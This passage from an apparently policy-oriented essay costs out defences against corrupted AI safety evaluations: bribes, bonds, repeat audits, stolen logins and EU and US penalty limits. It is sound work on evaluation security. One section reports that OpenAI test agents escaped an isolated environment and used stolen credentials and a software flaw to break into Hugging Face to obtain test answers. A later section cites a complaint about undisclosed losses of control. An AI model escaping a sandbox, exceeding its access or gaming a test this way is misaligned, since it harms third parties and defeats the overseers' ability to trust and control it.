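When several tests decide the result, the number of passes required determines how much a false pass or a false fail costs an attacker. If a model must pass all four tests and each costs $1 million to corrupt, buying a false pass for a model that would fail them all costs $4 million. But a rival can block a good model by corrupting one test for $1 million, far less than the $6 million a false fail was worth to the rival. If three passes out of four are enough, a false pass costs $3 million and a false fail $2 million. These figures assume that an attacker has to corrupt each test separately. If all four run on the same server, one break-in may be enough to corrupt all four results.

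By the same principle, an AI monitor's approval might be enough to let an AI system take an action that people can undo, such as editing a draft. For an action they can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a log, the developer could also require a person's approval, so that a single corrupted monitor could not authorise it.

### The case for keeping the rule

Comparing an attack's cost with its gain is still useful. Developers, suppliers, rivals, speculators and most bribed insiders are after money, and they have reason to corrupt an evaluation far more often than states do. If 95 of every 100 potential attackers wanted a profit, making the attack unprofitable would leave investigators with five to worry about.

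It also hinders the other five. An evaluator who would take $60,000 from a developer might take it from a spy posing as one, and a flaw that anyone can exploit for $5,000 can be exploited by a state too. Closing the cheap channels forces a state to use its own specialists, who could be attacking something else. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, a large but limited number.

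A sceptic could object that developers who meet a minimum standard will tend to stop there. Stopping there would be a mistake, because in Anthropic's incidents, tests with nothing worth stealing still went badly wrong. An evaluator that has made corruption unprofitable should therefore say which adversaries its estimate of G included. It should state separately which RAND level it meets and what its models could reach if its monitoring failed.

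## A worked budget for a pre-release evaluation

Every figure in this example is invented except the legal penalties. A developer can't release a new model until it passes a safety evaluation. An honest evaluator would fail the model, and the developer would need a month to fix it. A false pass would therefore bring the release forward by a month, which would be worth $40 million in profit. An independent fund sets the security budget and covers ten evaluations a year, all with similar stakes.

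Only one firm can do the evaluations. It expects to make $2 million from future contracts and has nothing else to lose. It might take a smaller bribe if it thought nobody would find out, but this example assumes it asks for the full $2 million. The developer pays the bribe and is still $38 million better off.

Hiring more firms like this one would hardly help. If three had to approve the model, the bribes would cost $6 million. The fund would need 21 approvals to push the total above $40 million.

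### Bonds, repeats and a staged release

The fund could ask evaluators to post bonds. If three members of a five-member panel must approve the model, and each has a 50% chance of losing its bond after a false approval, the bond formula gives $40 million/(3 × 0.5), or about $26.7 million each. Few individuals could post that much, and the panel would have to lock up about $133 million in total. With the earlier assumptions about interest and wrongful forfeiture, this would cost about $6.7 million per evaluation, or $67 million a year.

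Bonds also don't replace audits, because an evaluator loses its bond only if someone discovers the false pass. If repeating an evaluation exposes 80% of false passes, the fund would have to repeat 62.5% of evaluations to give an evaluator that issues a false pass a 50% chance of losing its bond.

It is cheaper to penalise the developer, which has more money than the evaluators. Suppose a second team repeats a random 25% of evaluations, again with an 80% chance of exposing a false pass. The developer's chance of being caught is then 20%, so by the audit condition the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If the fund can impose at most $100 million, it has to repeat at least half the evaluations, which costs about $2 million a year at $400,000 per repeat.

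| Plan | Penalty needed | Yearly cost of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 25% | $200 million | $1 million |
| Repeat 50% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Repeat all | $50 million | $4 million |
| Repeat 25% and stage the release | $50 million | $1 million |

In the staged release, a quarter of customers get the model in the first month and the rest get it a month later. This cuts the gain from a false pass to $10 million, and therefore the penalty needed at the original audit rate to $50 million. However, a developer whose model deserved to pass would lose up to $30 million in profit from a single release. Repeating every evaluation would instead cost the fund another $3 million a year. When comparing the two options, the fund could easily overlook the developer's loss because it doesn't pay for it.

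Staging is therefore poor value if used only as a deterrent while the fund can still pay for more repeats. The case for it is stronger when a false pass could do serious harm, because fewer people would have the dangerous model in the first month.

The fund should use a separate random draw for each evaluation to decide whether to repeat it, so the number of repeats will vary from year to year. A budget for eight repeats will be enough in about 99% of years, so the fund needs $1.2 million in reserve on top of the $2 million it expects to spend.

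### A stolen login for $50,000

Suppose a thief can steal an evaluator's login for $50,000 and change the grades before the report goes out. The developer no longer needs to bribe anyone. Since the cheapest working channel sets C, the cost of corruption falls from $2 million to $50,000. Even a $26.7 million bond would make no difference, because the attacker never approaches the panel.

The theft also lowers the expected penalty, because a repeat evaluation may show that the result was false without showing who changed it, and there is no bribed evaluator to testify. If the fund could prove the developer's involvement in only a quarter of the cases it discovered, repeating half the evaluations would produce an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × $100 million = $10 million. The developer would still expect to net about $30 million. Repeating every evaluation would raise the expected penalty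 to only $20 million.

The fund therefore has to block this route before it spends money on the others. With an expected penalty of $10 million, the theft loses money on average once its chance of success falls below about 25%. Hardware login keys and a check of each report against a copy of the grades on a separate system would help, at an assumed cost of $300,000 a year. If these measures cut the chance of success to 10%, the theft would bring in $4 million on average and cost about $10 million in expected penalties.

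If the fund penalised the developer for any false pass, whoever caused it, a rival could spend $50,000 on a stolen login, plant a false pass and trigger a $100 million penalty for the developer.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Hugging Face's investigation, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The case shows that an evaluator has to protect answers wherever they are stored, including on other companies' servers, but it isn't evidence that $50,000 is or isn't a realistic price.

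### Whether the law would impose a large enough penalty

So far the $100 million penalty is an assumption. Of the EU, California and New York laws written for AI developers, only the EU's allows a fine that large, and only against a large company.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for deliberate or negligent breaches, including supplying misleading information in response to a request. A developer would need a turnover of at least $3.3 billion to face a $100 million fine, and $6.7 billion to face the $200 million fine needed at the 25% audit rate. The Commission must also keep the fine in proportion to the breach, so a developer may expect to pay much less than the maximum.

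These EU powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). If a quarter of the $40 million came from European customers, each month off the European market would cost the developer another $10 million.

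American state laws allow much smaller penalties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, bill text). An amendment reduced these limits from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports the same reduced limits in Illinois, which will also require third-party audits from January 2028.

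When the fund repeats half the evaluations, the developer has a 40% chance of being caught. These are the largest gains that each maximum penalty could deter at that probability.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $120 million |
| EU, developer with turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €6 million |
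| California, one violation | $1 million | $400,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $400,000 |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | $1.2 million |

In the invented case, a developer certain to pay California's $1 million penalty would still make $39 million before the cost of the attack. One false pass might count as several violations, but penalties would reach $100 million only with 100 violations in California or 34 in New York. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties under the law could run into millions of dollars, which would still be far too little in the invented case.

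Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, with much heavier penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

A law may also fail to cover the case. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. When California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, it relied instead on its Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

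The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 40,000 violations to get $100 million from one of them. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Taking back the profits can't deter cheating on its own, because a developer would lose only what it gained, and only if it were caught. But if a developer has a 40% chance of being caught and would have to return the $40 million, the additional penalty needed to deter it falls from $100 million to $60 million.

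The fund therefore can't rely on the law and should write a penalty into its contract with the developer. Before the evaluation, the developer would agree to pay $100 million if an independent panel found that it had corrupted the result. American courts generally won't enforce a contract term meant to punish rather than compensate, so the fund would have to justify the sum as a reasonable estimate of the harm. If it couldn't, it would have to accept a smaller penalty and repeat more evaluations.

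Evaluators also have to keep evidence for as long as punishment is possible. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft EU procedure would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and that investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. An evaluator that deletes its transcripts after two years could leave the Office with little evidence.

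### What happens if an estimate is ten times too high or low

All the numbers in a real budget would be inexact, so the fund needs to know which errors matter. The table assumes a $100 million penalty and a closed login route. It also counts the $2 million bribe as a cost to the attacker, which lowers the starting audit rate from 50% to 47.5%.

| Change | Share of evaluations to repeat | Yearly cost |
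|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | $1.9 million |
| Gain falls to $4 million | 2.5% | $100,000 |
| Gain rises to $400 million | No rate is enough | – |
| Detection rises to 100%, the maximum | 38% | $1.5 million |
| Detection falls to 8% | No rate is enough | – |
| Bribe falls to $200,000 | 49.8% | $2 million |
| Bribe rises to $20 million | 25% | $1 million |

The fund can tolerate a large error in its estimate of the bribe. If the evaluator would accept $200,000 instead of $2 million, the fund still repeats about half the evaluations. If the evaluator would demand $20 million, the fund wastes about $1 million a year on unnecessary repeats. The price of the stolen login matters even less, because the fund has to close that route whether the login costs $5,000 or $500,000.

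Errors in G and d are much more serious. Even if the fund repeated every evaluation, with 80% detection it could deter a gain of only about $80 million. If the gain were actually $400 million, the fund would need a penalty of about $500 million, or a staged release that gave the model to no more than about a fifth of customers in the first month. It would need the same measures if the gain were $40 million but repeats exposed only 8% of false passes. In that second case, the fund should first try to improve the repeats, for example by giving the second team access to the model's training records.

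Overestimating G is expensive but safe. If a false pass were worth only $4 million, the fund could repeat one evaluation every four years and save $1.8 million a year.

Detection may be worse than it looks. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone relying on the company's public reports would have known about no more than a third of them. SB 53 depends on companies disclosing evidence and on government bodies checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

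The fund should therefore put more effort into estimating the gain and testing the repeats than into finding out exactly what a bribe would cost.

### The budget and when to review it

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Protecting logins and results | $300,000 |
| Repeating half the evaluations | $2 million |
| Planting errors to measure detection | $200,000 |
| A bounty for ways to change a verdict, and staff to check reports | $500,000 |
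| Total | $3 million |

This comes to $300,000 per evaluation, less than 1% of what a false pass is worth to the developer. If the protection would prevent one false pass a year, it is worth buying when that pass would do more than $3 million of harm.

The fund could recheck its estimates on a schedule similar to the one New York's law sets for large developers. Those developers will have to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, publish a report with each new frontier model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

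| When | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Before each evaluation | The gain, including who will rely on the result |
| Every three months | The cheapest attack, including new tools and bounty reports |
| Every year | The detection probability and the penalties that laws and contracts allow |
| Immediately | Any estimate affected by a break-in, a change of evaluator or a newly published attack |

Between reviews, a bounty can go unclaimed because hardly anyone is looking. Suppose the fund offers $400,000 for a way to turn a fail into a pass, and only three people try, for 40 hours each. If their time is worth $200 an hour, the unclaimed prize shows only that $24,000 worth of searching wasn't enough, not that an attack would cost $400,000. The fund should record how many people search and for how long, and treat a drop in either as a reason to raise the reward or invite more people.

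Another warning sign is a long run of repeats that find nothing. If a fifth of evaluations were corrupt and repeats exposed 80% of false passes, five repeats a year would find nothing in 42% of years, and the chance of three such years in a row would be 7%. Three clean years would therefore be encouraging if the fund could trust the 80% figure. If repeats exposed only 8% of false passes, the chance of three clean years would be 79%.

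To find out which it is, the fund can alter some of the grades in a copy of an old evaluation and see how many the second team catches. If the team catches 60% of them instead of 80%, and would catch the same share of real false passes, the fund has to repeat two-thirds of evaluations, at a cost of about $2.7 million a year.

The most urgent sign is a new use of the result. If an insurer offers developers who pass a discount worth $10 million, the gain rises to $50 million and the fund has to repeat 62.5% of evaluations. If a government then requires a pass for a contract worth $30 million in profit, the gain reaches $80 million and the fund has to repeat them all. If any further use would raise the gain above that, the fund has to negotiate a larger penalty or tell the new user not to rely on the evaluation.
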